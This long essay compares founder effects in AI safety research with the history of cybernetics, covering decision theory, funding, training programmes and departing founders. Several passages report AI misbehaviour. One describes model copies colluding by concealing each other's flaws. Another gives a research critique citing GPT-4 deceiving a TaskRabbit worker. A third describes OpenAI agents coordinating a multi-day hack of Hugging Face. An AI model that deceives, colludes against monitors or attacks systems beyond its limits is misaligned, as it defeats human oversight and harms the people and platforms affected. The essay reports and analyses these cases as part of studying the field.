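Decision theory studies how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. It is a better test than racing because commercial pressure cannot explain the interest in it. Its best-known puzzle is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in an open box, and puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the player to take the closed box alone. After the predictor has acted, the player may take either the closed box alone or both boxes.

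If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take one box average $990,000 and players who take both average $11,000. Under evidential decision theory, a choice is evidence about what the predictor did, so a player should take one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Under causal decision theory, a player should take both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already in them and the open box adds $1,000 either way.

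In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the agent chooses as if it were determining the output of a calculation that the predictor has also run. In Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent follows the policy it would have wanted before it learned anything about its situation. Under both theories, the agent takes only one box in Newcomb's problem. It also cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

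These puzzles are less far-fetched for software than for people, because an AI may meet its own copies or a rival that has studied its code. In a 2018 debate, Yudkowsky gave the example of two agents dividing $10. One proposes a split, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. If the second agent has predictably committed to refusing anything under $9.99, a causal agent takes that commitment as given, offers $9.99 and keeps a cent.

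An obvious objection is that a self-improving AI could repair its decision theory along with its other faults. Yudkowsky replied that a causal agent would use causal reasoning to design its successor, which would then have the same weakness. His opponent answered that the first superintelligence could prevent any rival from existing. Yudkowsky conceded that a first AI that had a narrow task and could not modify itself could plausibly get by with causal decision theory. That concession weakens the case for solving the problem first. People close to MIRI have since also justified the work by arguing that the standard theories' odd recommendations are a sign that nobody properly understands decisions, and that better understanding should help with other questions about AI.

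Dai now calls it a fluke that decision theory became a central concern of AI safety. Part of his evidence is an informal experiment by Yudkowsky, who put off publishing his own decision theory so that he could use it to test people's competence at this kind of research. Yudkowsky dropped hints, mostly that the theory had to do with Newcomb's problem or cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and had people at the institute try to work out the rest. Dai says none of them got very close until he published his own theory, which combined a guess at Yudkowsky's idea with his own thinking and other people's discussions on LessWrong, the online forum where Yudkowsky's followers gathered.

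Although the experiment was small and the account of it is Dai's recollection, it suggests that the theory was hard to find, even for sympathetic people with hints. But Dai had already explored similar ideas for another purpose, and Gary Drescher, an independent researcher, was looking for a theory on which an agent would take one box and cooperate. Drescher tried several versions and remained unconvinced by Dai's. So several people had thought of the problem, but they had not reached the same answer. Dai's own experience is more telling, because he says he was interested in both AI safety and decision theory but did not connect them until he saw Yudkowsky's hints.

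Dai's other evidence is that AI companies, where Yudkowsky has less influence, show little interest in decision theory. Another participant's quick search found no mention of it on OpenAI's main site and one on Anthropic's, in a 2022 paper that tested language models on variants of Newcomb's problem. The models tended to take one box. Anthropic's researchers cared about the result because developers may use one copy of a model to check another copy's plans. A copy that uses evidential reasoning might not report a flaw, because its own silence is evidence that the other copy will also stay silent.

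That practical reason to care about decision theory supports the main reply to Dai. A safety researcher argued that many of these questions become fairly obvious once people think about digital minds and simulations, and that similar theories would have become popular anyway. He said decision theory comes up reasonably often when he talks with safety staff at the leading companies, usually when they discuss whether copies of a model might collude. Dai answered that most people who think about digital minds have never written down a formal decision theory. He also considered the interest in collusion more peripheral than the early belief that humanity must solve decision theory before it builds advanced AI.

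Other replies attribute the interest to the period. Before large language models, general intelligence looked more likely to have a simple mathematical core, and decision theory was a natural place to look for it. There may also have been a selection effect, because anyone who campaigned about AI decades before it existed had to believe that mathematics could reveal something about it in advance, and decision theory was the mathematics available. A less flattering suggestion, which its author had only heard second-hand, is that the institute worked on decision theory partly because it had people who could do it.

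Academic philosophy offers a comparison, since philosophers had argued about Newcomb's problem for decades independently of Yudkowsky. *On Functional Decision Theory* is a philosopher's referee report on a paper by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, which presented a later version of the theory. The referee admired much of Yudkowsky's other writing but recommended major revisions, and the journal rejected the paper. He published his report to explain why the theory had trouble gaining acceptance among philosophers and, separately, why he thought it was wrong.

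This evidence supports a narrower claim than Dai's. People who think seriously about copied software will probably run into these puzzles eventually. But the belief that the puzzles were urgent and the preference for one family of answers look like founder effects, because neither spread far among people who had come to decision theory by another route.

### The field without Yudkowsky and Bostrom

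People also disagree about what would have happened if neither man had taken up the subject. One participant in the debate guessed that the world of 2025 would have looked much the same, with AI progress perhaps six months to a year behind. The Turing test was already widely known, science fiction was full of robot takeovers, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would overtake people. Yudkowsky introduced founders to funders, but on this view other people would have started the same process a little later.

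An opponent replied that people who argue this way treat technology as predetermined. Solar power lost momentum for a couple of decades after the 1970s because excitement and market pressure faded. If Microsoft and Facebook had led AI development, they might not have focused on language models, and there would have been no decade of debate about risk to draw on. The opponent also pointed to differences between companies that started with a concern for safety and those that did not.

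Most of this argument is about AI, and the two sides disagree less about AI safety. Even the person who expected a similar world thought it would have less attention to catastrophe and less alignment work, and that difference is the founder effect in question.

Dai has better evidence that the field needed somebody unusual. Vinge, a computer science professor, set out much of the argument in a 1993 essay, yet as far as Dai knows, Vinge had no contact with anyone in AI safety. Dai read one of Vinge's novels as a first-year student in 1994 and began to worry about an AI takeover, but assumed that plenty of smarter people would deal with it and went into cryptography. The people who eventually took up the problem were mostly very young. Ngo does not find this surprising, because established researchers have more to lose, and he considers seven years a short gap. Dai countered that established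 researchers founded cryptography, game theory and the theory of computation.

Some people reached the field by another route. One researcher who later worked on safety at OpenAI entered the field before reading *Superintelligence*, and knew about MIRI but disliked its approach. This researcher had a background in numerical algorithms and thought many of the founders' intuitions were flawed but not hard to fix. Soon afterwards, though, the researcher learned a great deal from Christiano and others, so even this route was not fully independent.

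### From online writing to a training programme

Yudkowsky reached people through writing that anyone could read online, whereas McCulloch had invited a small group to meet in person. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing with their decision to join the field. It included essays on existential risk and a very long piece of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Someone who read all of it had probably absorbed much of his framing before meeting anyone in the field.

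Ngo divides people in the field into waves. His "founders" are eleven people who built its early institutions and ideas before about 2015, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Dai, the economist Robin Hanson and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The "old guard" joined or supported them in the same years, and included Christiano and Chris Olah, who became known for studying the inner workings of neural networks. The "safety scalers", including Ngo himself, arrived between about 2015 and 2020, as *Superintelligence* found readers, OpenAI opened, DeepMind set up a safety team, and members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with given resources, began urging people into the field. Ngo calls everyone who has arrived since then "newcomers".

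Ngo warns that he based the scheme on gossip and fuzzy intuitions. He worries that the later waves may lack people capable of founding a field, since he still has his most insightful conversations with people who were there at the start. He offers several explanations, including the decline of blogging and a change in the kind of person the field attracts. He also suggests that founders look brilliant to people who work within the framework those founders created, which seems more likely to me than the other explanations, or at least should be ruled out first.

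Newcomers increasingly enter the field through formal programmes. The best known is MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors for a few months. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the summer 2026 programme received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers (5.7%). Transformer had reported a roughly twentyfold rise in applications over the preceding three years. MATS counted 631 alumni in August 2026 and reported that 75% of those who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security.

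This is close to what Weber meant by routinisation, since a stranger can now apply, pass a test and get a stipend. MATS used a language model to screen applications and score them against set criteria before mentors ranked the candidates. In earlier rounds, each mentor's group ran its own review. The applicants' interests have also moved away from the founders' questions, with 1,683 choosing the empirical track and 687 choosing theory, including some who chose both.

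The scoring still favours people who are already close to the field. For the empirical track, research skills make up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then multiplies the research part by 1 if an applicant's experience directly matches the mentors' work, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.6 if it is distant. If two applicants would each get 80 points on every part, the one with direct experience keeps all 80, while the one with distant experience gets 24 + 28 + 12 = 64. Mentors have a good reason to want people who can start at once, but the rule will tend to reproduce the mentors' existing research.

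### A small circle of donors

Federal funding agencies have shown little appetite for alignment research, so nonprofits have turned to donors who worry about advanced AI, many of them connected to effective altruism. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these figures for technical AI safety, security and efforts to build the field:

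| Period | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| August 2026 alone | $352 million |
| All of 2026, as projected | More than $1 billion |

Transformer had estimated only a little over $205 million from January 2024 to late 2025, probably because outsiders can't see private grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 overview of donors, also had to rely on public grants, and its compiler did not know how much was given privately.

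The Bulletin shows that other funders can make much smaller grants than Coefficient Giving. One gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, while Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for a single new organisation, Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

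Such concentrated funding gives a few people's judgement a lot of weight. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. A mistaken view of which research matters could therefore spread through hiring at many organisations that look independent. Most of the funder's AI teams plan for a range of possible dates for advanced AI, while one concentrates on the next few years. This reduces the risk from a wrong forecast more than the risk from a wrong framing of the problem. Coefficient Giving also funds some of its critics. It is the main funder of Transformer, which has written at length about the field's dependence on a small group of donors.

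### The charge of insularity

Transformer reports that people in AI safety cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area, especially Berkeley, and in London, where they often share offices, homes and friends. They publish on preprint servers and on LessWrong more than in journals. To join the more selective AI Alignment Forum, people need the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for avoiding the usual machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

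Interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, has surged. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers were rediscovering existing methods because they did not engage with mainstream conferences and journals. If Hendrycks is right, this would be a founder effect in a later generation, with Anthropic's founders having the influence Yudkowsky had earlier.

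Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues made the most detailed version of the charge in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They examined research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They observed that a small, overlapping set of researchers from a tight-knit community had written most of the papers, and that these researchers already believed very powerful AI could arrive soon. They thought these researchers risked seeing what they expected to see.

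They draw a comparison with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace also began as an enthusiast, with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. He then recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange. Funders withdrew from the whole subject after Terrace published.

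Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the work on scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** People often cite the story of GPT-4 deceiving a worker on the TaskRabbit website into solving a test meant to keep out bots. They seldom add that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.
- **Missing controls.** In one study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The result is also what one would expect from a model that simply follows instructions.
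- **Unclear theory.** A model with two conflicting orders may waver between completing a task and shutting down. If the orders concerned which dessert to recommend, nobody would call the wavering dangerous.
- **Loaded language.** Papers describe models as "pretending" or as "willing" to do harm when simpler descriptions would fit the results.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and accepted much of it. He agreed that a claim about how often a model will misbehave needs proper controls, but argued that other claims need less. For example, one clear violation would disprove a developer's claim that its model always follows its rules. He rejected the complaint about language, arguing that if a model plays a character, it is reasonable to describe what the character wants.

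His distinction seems right, but most of the criticism of the frequency claims still holds. The critique is weaker where it attributes bad methods to a close community. The Gardners, Terrace and the other ape researchers ran separate projects and went wrong without being a close group, though they all strongly wanted a particular result. AI safety researchers could have the same problem in any city, but friends who agree with one another are less likely to notice it.

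Summerfield and colleagues complained, among other things, that contrived scenarios reveal little about behaviour in the real world. In 2026, however, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hack doesn't repair the earlier experiments, but worries about agents escaping their limits no longer depend on invented stories about company emails. Redwood's chief scientist helped to run an independent investigation of the incident, so even the outside scrutiny involved one of Coefficient Giving's large grantees.

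Defenders of the field's insularity mainly argue that it saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also unreliable, and overworked reviewers pass papers to ChatGPT. Trust between acquaintances also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting a team, said he had to vet applications from strangers but not from friends.

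Quick decisions have also helped outsiders. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A slower process might have protected the field's standards, but it would also have delayed a distinguished newcomer's entry.

AI safety is becoming less of a closed circle. Its advocates once sounded to Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, like people recruiting for a religion, but she now calls the subject "super, super hot" in universities and says academia has no shortage of students. The companies have their own safety teams, and MATS draws mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Some of the most pointed criticism of the field's methods now comes from Summerfield and colleagues, civil servants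 who study the same risks at the British government's AI Security Institute.

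## What happened when founders withdrew

### The plan for MIT

By 1951 Wiener and McCulloch were close friends and about to become colleagues. McCulloch gave up a permanent professorship in Chicago to lead a group at MIT's well-funded Research Laboratory of Electronics, the successor to the wartime radar laboratory. Pitts and Lettvin were to work with him. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in a 2005 review of a Wiener biography for The New York Review of Books, describes the plan as an attempt to connect Wiener's theory of feedback with living neurons and brains. It would have brought together Wiener's mathematics of control and McCulloch's logic of nerve cells, which had developed largely apart.

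Pitts and Lettvin, delighted with their new equipment, sent Wiener and Rosenblueth a mock-courtly letter addressed to "most noble, magnanimous and puissant lords". Wiener responded with a telegram to a colleague, which Malapi-Nelson (2015) reproduces in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, a doctoral thesis on the collapse of cybernetics. Wiener called the letter impertinent and declared all connection between himself and their projects permanently abolished. He sent McCulloch no explanation, though he disparaged him to mutual colleagues.

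The three men thought at first that it would pass. Wiener had fallen out with people before, and MIT's president kept a folder of Wiener's resignation letters. But this time Wiener did not relent. Dyson and Malapi-Nelson both date the break to 1951, while the encyclopedia article *Warren Sturgis McCulloch* dates McCulloch's work at the MIT laboratory from 1952, so the collaboration seems to have ended before it properly began.

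### The biographers' explanation

Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman proposed a cause in their biography of Wiener, *Dark Hero of the Information Age* (2005). Wiener's wife, Margaret, disapproved of McCulloch and his free-living household. According to the biographers, she told her husband over dinner in Mexico that McCulloch's young colleagues had seduced the Wieners' daughter Barbara while she was a student lodging with the McCullochs. The story was false, but Wiener believed it without checking it. He was also severely depressed. He had been writing about his unhappy childhood, and publishers kept rejecting the manuscript. According to Malapi-Nelson, the joke letter reached him the day after the dinner.

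Brown (2006) called the biography extensively researched in a review that shares its title, *Dark Hero of the Information Age*. Dyson found the evidence convincing but still wondered whether the story was true. The claim that Margaret made the accusation comes only from Rosenblueth, who told Lettvin and others about ten years after the event and died in 1970. Margaret died in 1989 and never spoke to the biographers. They relied heavily on her two daughters, who had not been on speaking terms with her. Malapi-Nelson accepts the explanation, but he takes it from the biography, so his agreement adds little evidence.

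The telegram and the long silence are much better established than the accusation. Depression and a badly timed joke might explain the telegram, but they do not easily explain why Wiener kept away from his friends for the remaining twelve years or so of his life. Some private injury seems likely, and the biographers' version at least has a witness. None of the proposed causes involves the quality of the research. The case is useful for studying dependence on founders because Wiener did not leave a project that was already failing.

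### What Pitts lost

Pitts suffered most. Wiener had brought him to MIT, supervised him, found him grants and jobs, and pushed him to finish things, which he was bad at. Malapi-Nelson thinks that Pitts, who had run away from a violent home, saw Wiener as a father. After the break, Pitts burned his doctoral research on three-dimensional networks of neurons, avoided people and drank heavily. He was almost thirty years younger than Wiener but outlived him by only five years, dying of an alcohol-related illness.

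Pitts did not stop work altogether. He and three colleagues wrote the MIT group's best-known paper, published in 1959, on the visual system of the frog. They found that the frog's eye picks out certain features, such as small dark moving objects, before it sends a signal to the brain. According to Gefter's essay on Pitts, Lettvin thought this result added to Pitts's despair, because logic in the brain seemed to matter less than Pitts had believed. His decline therefore probably had an intellectual cause as well as a personal one, though the loss of Wiener is a better explanation for the burned thesis and the drinking.

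Pitts was also the person best placed to replace Wiener in the collaboration, because he knew the mathematics and the physiology and had worked with both Wiener and McCulloch. When Wiener withdrew, McCulloch's group lost its senior mathematician and then much of the work of Pitts, its junior one. Nobody could continue Pitts's thesis because the only full account of it had burned.

### The damage to cybernetics

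Oliver Selfridge, one of the youngest members of the circle, said in blunter language that the break had wrecked cybernetics. Wiener, who had named the subject, was right there at MIT, but the others had no contact with him. Dyson thinks, more narrowly, that the break ended Wiener's own venture into biology and his hope of uniting it with cybernetics.

The order of events supports Dyson. Wiener had already missed the Macy conference of March 1951, and the break is usually dated between late that year and 1952, so the quarrel probably did not cause him to leave the conferences, though it removed any chance of his return. McCulloch chaired two more meetings after the quarrel, and the frog research also went ahead without Wiener.

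Malapi-Nelson nevertheless considers the original cybernetics dead by 1954, and writes that not even informal gatherings took place in America after the last Macy conference. This is hard to reconcile with Umpleby's chronology, in which von Foerster spent a sabbatical year with Rosenblueth and McCulloch and then founded the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at Illinois in 1958. Several conferences on self-organising systems followed in the early 1960s, and Ashby moved from England to Illinois after being invited at one of them in 1961. Ties like these let a group survive the loss of its most prominent member. Rosenblueth, Wiener's old collaborator, stayed in contact with others in the group even after Wiener had cut himself off from McCulloch.

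Malapi-Nelson would reply that the Illinois laboratory changed the field so much that its existence only confirmed the death of the old one. He may be right about the ideas, but his account doesn't fit the people, because von Foerster, Ashby and McCulloch had all taken part in the Macy meetings.

Cybernetics also kept gaining public attention and spreading abroad. Wiener had become famous in 1947 by refusing to do any more military work, and he spent his later years lecturing and advising. Nehru welcomed him to India, where Wiener urged the government to found technical institutes. Soviet officials celebrated him but ignored him when he told them that science must be free of political ideology. The Soviet government funded cybernetics generously, partly because some officials hoped it would supply a theory for running a planned economy. Wiener died in Stockholm, where he had gone to lecture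 on cybernetics.

This fame shows that cybernetics continued after the Macy series ended, and that Wiener's withdrawal from one group left him free to promote the subject to many others. It doesn't prove that the field was healthy, because it did not give American students a degree programme or a laboratory to join. Dyson considers the Russian enthusiasm more philosophical than practical.

The Ratio Club in London, a dining and discussion club whose members had no part in the quarrel, offers a rough comparison. Attendance began to fall after 1952. The club met four times in 1953, three times in 1954 and twice in 1955, then held a final reunion in 1958. Historians of the club, as Malapi-Nelson summarises them, mention late journeys home, the cost of travel and the loss of excitement once cybernetics had become respectable. The British group kept Wiener's friendship but faded at about the same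 time as the American one, so small discussion groups can evidently break up without a scandal.

Malapi-Nelson also rejects the view that symbolic AI ended cybernetics by taking its funding. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on the limits of perceptrons, which were simple artificial neural networks, is usually given as the event that finished cybernetics, but by then the original movement had been scattered for over a decade. This timing rules out the book as the cause, but not competition in general. Umpleby says the two groups separated at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth, where some people wanted to understand the brain and others wanted to write useful programs, and that they had little to do with one another afterwards.

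Dyson's own explanation is also about competition. Wiener understood both digital and analogue methods but wrote about communication almost entirely in analogue terms, as continuously varying quantities. As digital computers spread and engineers learned Shannon's theory, cybernetics came to look out of date. Losing McCulloch and Pitts, the colleagues who treated neurons as on-or-off devices, may have strengthened Wiener's analogue habits. It cannot have been the main reason for them, because his 1948 book was already written that way.

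On this evidence, Wiener's break with McCulloch and Pitts ended a promising collaboration and helped to ruin Pitts's life. It may also have deprived cybernetics of a mathematical theory of the brain that would have given the field a firmer core, but nobody knows whether the three men would have found one.

### Von Neumann's quieter exit

Von Neumann gave the opening talk at the first Macy conference in 1946, but by that November he had written to Wiener that he doubted the human brain was the right place to start. McCulloch and Pitts had shown that a network of formal neurons can carry out any operation that someone can describe precisely, so he thought that knowing the brain performs an operation reveals very little about how it does so.

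More than one small network can compute "one or the other but not both". One is built from "or" and "and" units. Another uses a unit that fires when the first input is on and the second is off, a unit that does the reverse, and a third that fires when either of them does. Both networks have three units and give the same answer to every input, so an investigator could tell them apart only by looking inside, and the brain is about the hardest thing in nature to look inside. Von Neumann suggested studying viruses instead, because a virus can get itself reproduced and is small enough that scientists might hope to learn its whole structure.

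Malapi-Nelson treats the letter as a severe blow to the theory behind cybernetics and links it to a rift between Wiener and von Neumann. Wiener had arranged an MIT post for von Neumann, who used the offer to get money for a computer at Princeton and then turned the post down. Von Neumann also took Wiener's engineer, Bigelow. Wiener later snored through von Neumann's lectures, and von Neumann sat in the front row at Wiener's and noisily turned the pages of *The New York Times*.

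Dyson reads the same letter as long, friendly and eager for a reply. He points out that Wiener himself recommended Bigelow, and he thinks the two men went on respecting each other after von Neumann accepted government money and Wiener would not. The snoring is weak evidence of a feud, because Wiener also snored at other people's talks. Malapi-Nelson admits there is no proof of what strained the friendship. A gradual separation between two busy people with opposite views about weapons would explain most of it.

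The criticism also hurt McCulloch's programme more than Wiener's. As Malapi-Nelson notes, Wiener seems not to have reacted to it, perhaps because he cared more about messages, information and control than about any particular model of the neuron.

Von Neumann had stopped attending the conferences by 1951, but he took up computers, weapons research and a theory of machines that could build copies of themselves, none of which depended on the Macy group. He had engineers to build the computer, and other people could study his lectures. After his death in 1957, the philosopher and computer scientist Arthur Burks edited and completed his unfinished manuscript on self-reproducing machines. Nobody could do the same for Pitts, because his papers no longer existed.

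### Christiano leaves twice

Paul Christiano has left two posts in AI safety, and the work continued both times. At OpenAI he led the research on learning from human preferences, the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback. When he left in 2021, Jan Leike, a co-author of that research, arrived to lead the company's alignment work. The method had been published, and companies had a strong commercial reason to use it because it made language models more helpful, so it soon became standard.

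His next organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), began with theoretical research on alignment and a project called ARC Evals, which tested whether AI models could do dangerous things on their own. Beth Barnes, who ran the project, posted an August 2023 report on how language models handled realistic autonomous tasks, according to GreaterWrong's index of forum posts, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. Later that year ARC Evals became a separate organisation, now called METR.

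In April 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce named Christiano head of AI safety at the government's new AI Safety Institute. By then the evaluation work had its own leader, staff and name. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher with a doctorate in set theory, became executive director of what remained at ARC, and MATS's *Jacob Hilton* describes him in that role.

The theoretical agenda was a harder test because it was close to Christiano's own thinking and had no product or customers to keep it going. ARC wants to predict how a neural network will behave by working out what its parts do, instead of running it many times and counting the results. Suppose a program fails only when 20 independent coin tosses all come up heads, a chance of 1 in 1,048,576. Someone who ran the program 10,000 times would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures, but could calculate the risk without running it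 if they understood how it worked. A neural network is vastly more complicated, but ARC is betting that the same kind of reasoning can be made to work.

Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, explains how the method might help align a powerful AI. Researchers would watch the model during training and detect structure as it formed. They would use that structure to improve a mechanistic estimate of the model's behaviour (one derived from its inner workings), and then estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Finally, they would train the model to reduce that probability. The method is attractive because researchers would not need to observe a catastrophe first.

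Winer, a researcher at ARC speaking for himself and not the centre, reported that the agenda had developed a good deal over the previous 15 months, while Hilton was in charge. The main advance was the Matching Sampling Principle, roughly the idea that a mechanistic estimate should be able to do at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computing. It gave the staff concrete technical problems to work on. Winer also mentioned two earlier public accounts of the agenda, one by Hilton and one by David Matolcsi about its obstacles, and thought both were now out of date. So at least three people besides the founder had explained the agenda in print, and Winer, the most recent, was describing ideas that had become central while Christiano was not director.

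The Alignment Research Center has also turned part of the problem into a public contest, in which entrants try to improve on its algorithms for estimating the behaviour of random neural networks. The score does not depend on Christiano's opinion, which is a large change for an agenda that once relied on a few people's intuitions about what a good explanation would look like.

But Christiano never withdrew as completely as Wiener did. ARC's site lists recent joint work by Winer, Christiano and several others, so his colleagues could still get his help. ARC's experience shows that it could operate without its founder as director, but it is weaker evidence about what would have happened if he had stopped answering his colleagues' messages.

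### Christiano's present posts

Christiano is again ARC's executive director, and Hilton has stayed on as vice-president of research. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November, confirms that Christiano heads the centre. Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary, and that a failure would quite possibly become clear within a year. His return will make comparison with the Hilton years harder, since both leaders will have contributed to any new progress.

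He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. As a government adviser, he takes no part in any model evaluations or in anything involving OpenAI.

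Christiano moved closer to the AI companies because he was growing more alarmed. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Two months later he told Patel that the one-year risk looked more like 10% than 1%.

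METR has moved further from Paul Christiano, who founded its former parent. According to METR's *Paul Christiano*, he was once a technical adviser and board member but no longer has any affiliation with the organisation. METR still evaluates what AI models can do, and it conducted the outside investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. It is fortunate that METR no longer needs Christiano, because he sits on OpenAI's board and would otherwise be advising an evaluator of OpenAI. Separation is usually meant to protect a project if its founder leaves, but here it also prevents a conflict of interest.

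### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted a much shorter time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, set it up with Leike in July 2023. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. They planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run many copies of it.

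Both men left in May 2024. Within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and that the team had been struggling to get computing power. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, took over the company's alignment work, but he also left in August, for Anthropic.

It would be convenient to say that the team collapsed because only its founders understood the agenda. Its published work suggests otherwise. In December 2023 team members described experiments on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, which is the position people would be in with a superintelligence. They used a small model to label examples, trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and measured how much of the larger model's ability came through:

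recovered share = (trained score − weak score) / (full score − weak score)

If the small model scores 60%, and the large one scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the small one's labels, the share of the gap recovered is 15/30, or half. In one set of experiments, a model at about GPT-2's level supervised GPT-4, and the resulting model performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. Anyone with access to two suitable models could repeat the test and try to increase the share.

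Other people could therefore state the Superalignment agenda, and many could do the research, but they could not claim the promised fifth of the company's computing power. Sutskever's rank had made that promise possible, and even he and Leike seem to have had trouble getting the company to keep it. The team may have lost its backing before its leaders left, in which case they left partly because of the failure that people blame on their departure.

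Leike went to Anthropic within the month to continue the same research, and Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, November 2025), which was first written for Anthropic's staff, thanks Leike among others for commenting on it. People who wanted to keep working on the subject had somewhere else to go, unlike Pitts, whose position and friendships were all at MIT.

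ARC had two advantages over the Superalignment team when Christiano left. Its researchers could explain and extend the agenda, and Hilton had the authority to hire people and assign them to it. METR had gone further by becoming a separate organisation while its founder was still nearby. McCulloch had the laboratory, money and able colleagues to continue the physiology, but the joint theory had existed only as a plan among friends, so a successor had nothing to take over when the friendship ended.

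## What happened when founders turned pessimistic

Wiener began to withdraw from part of his own subject several years before he broke with McCulloch. He still believed in cybernetics, but he was afraid that it would work and that generals and factory owners would misuse it. MIRI's leaders became pessimistic around 2020 for a very different reason. They wanted alignment research to succeed but no longer believed it could do so in time.

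A founder who has lost hope gives recruits and donors a reason to leave, but one who fears how the subject will be used is also telling people that it is powerful, which may attract as many sponsors as it repels.

### Wiener's refusal

The atomic bombing of Japan in August 1945 made Wiener think hard about scientists' responsibilities. That autumn he wrote a letter of resignation to MIT's president, saying that he would leave science because scientists had become the military's armourers and had no control over their research. He stayed at MIT and, according to the encyclopedia article *Wiener, Norbert*, may never have sent the letter.

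Wiener then refused publicly when a researcher on a missile project at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. The *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). Wiener accepted that scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously wanted it, but he argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so was not necessarily innocent. The scientists who built the bomb, he wrote, had given unlimited power to the people they were least inclined to trust with it. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect anyone at home. He would not send the paper, and he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

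Wiener knew his protest would have little practical effect and called it pro forma. The government owned the paper, so the researcher could ask the government for it. He mainly wanted other scientists to think about what they would do if they got a similar request.

The magazine's editor introduced Wiener's indignation as typical of many American scientists. Fenwick (1947), however, in *Pure Science*, an article for the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, thought that most scientists were enjoying their new public esteem and unexpected pay rises. He called Wiener's refusal honourable but of limited use, and added that some of Wiener's critics had lower moral standards but better logic.

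### Who took the money

Wiener's colleagues accepted military money and did the work it funded. The Research Laboratory of Electronics, where McCulloch's group worked, depended heavily on funding from the armed services, and the group's 1959 paper on the frog's eye acknowledges support from the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. Jerome Wiesner, who joined the laboratory in 1946 and later became MIT's president, took part in many summer studies on military problems such as anti-submarine warfare, according to the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (2000). Von Neumann worked on weapons and used government money for his computer.

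Wiener's refusal is unlikely to have delayed any project for long, because many other able people were willing to help. It probably hurt cybernetics more than it hurt the military. The armed services were among the most generous funders of American electronics after the war, and the field's best-known founder could no longer introduce it to them.

### Factories without employees

Wiener applied the same reasoning to industry. In 1949 a leading corporation asked him whether it should start making servomechanisms, the feedback devices that keep a machine part at its intended position. He described his dilemma in a letter to the head of the American car workers' union, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949).

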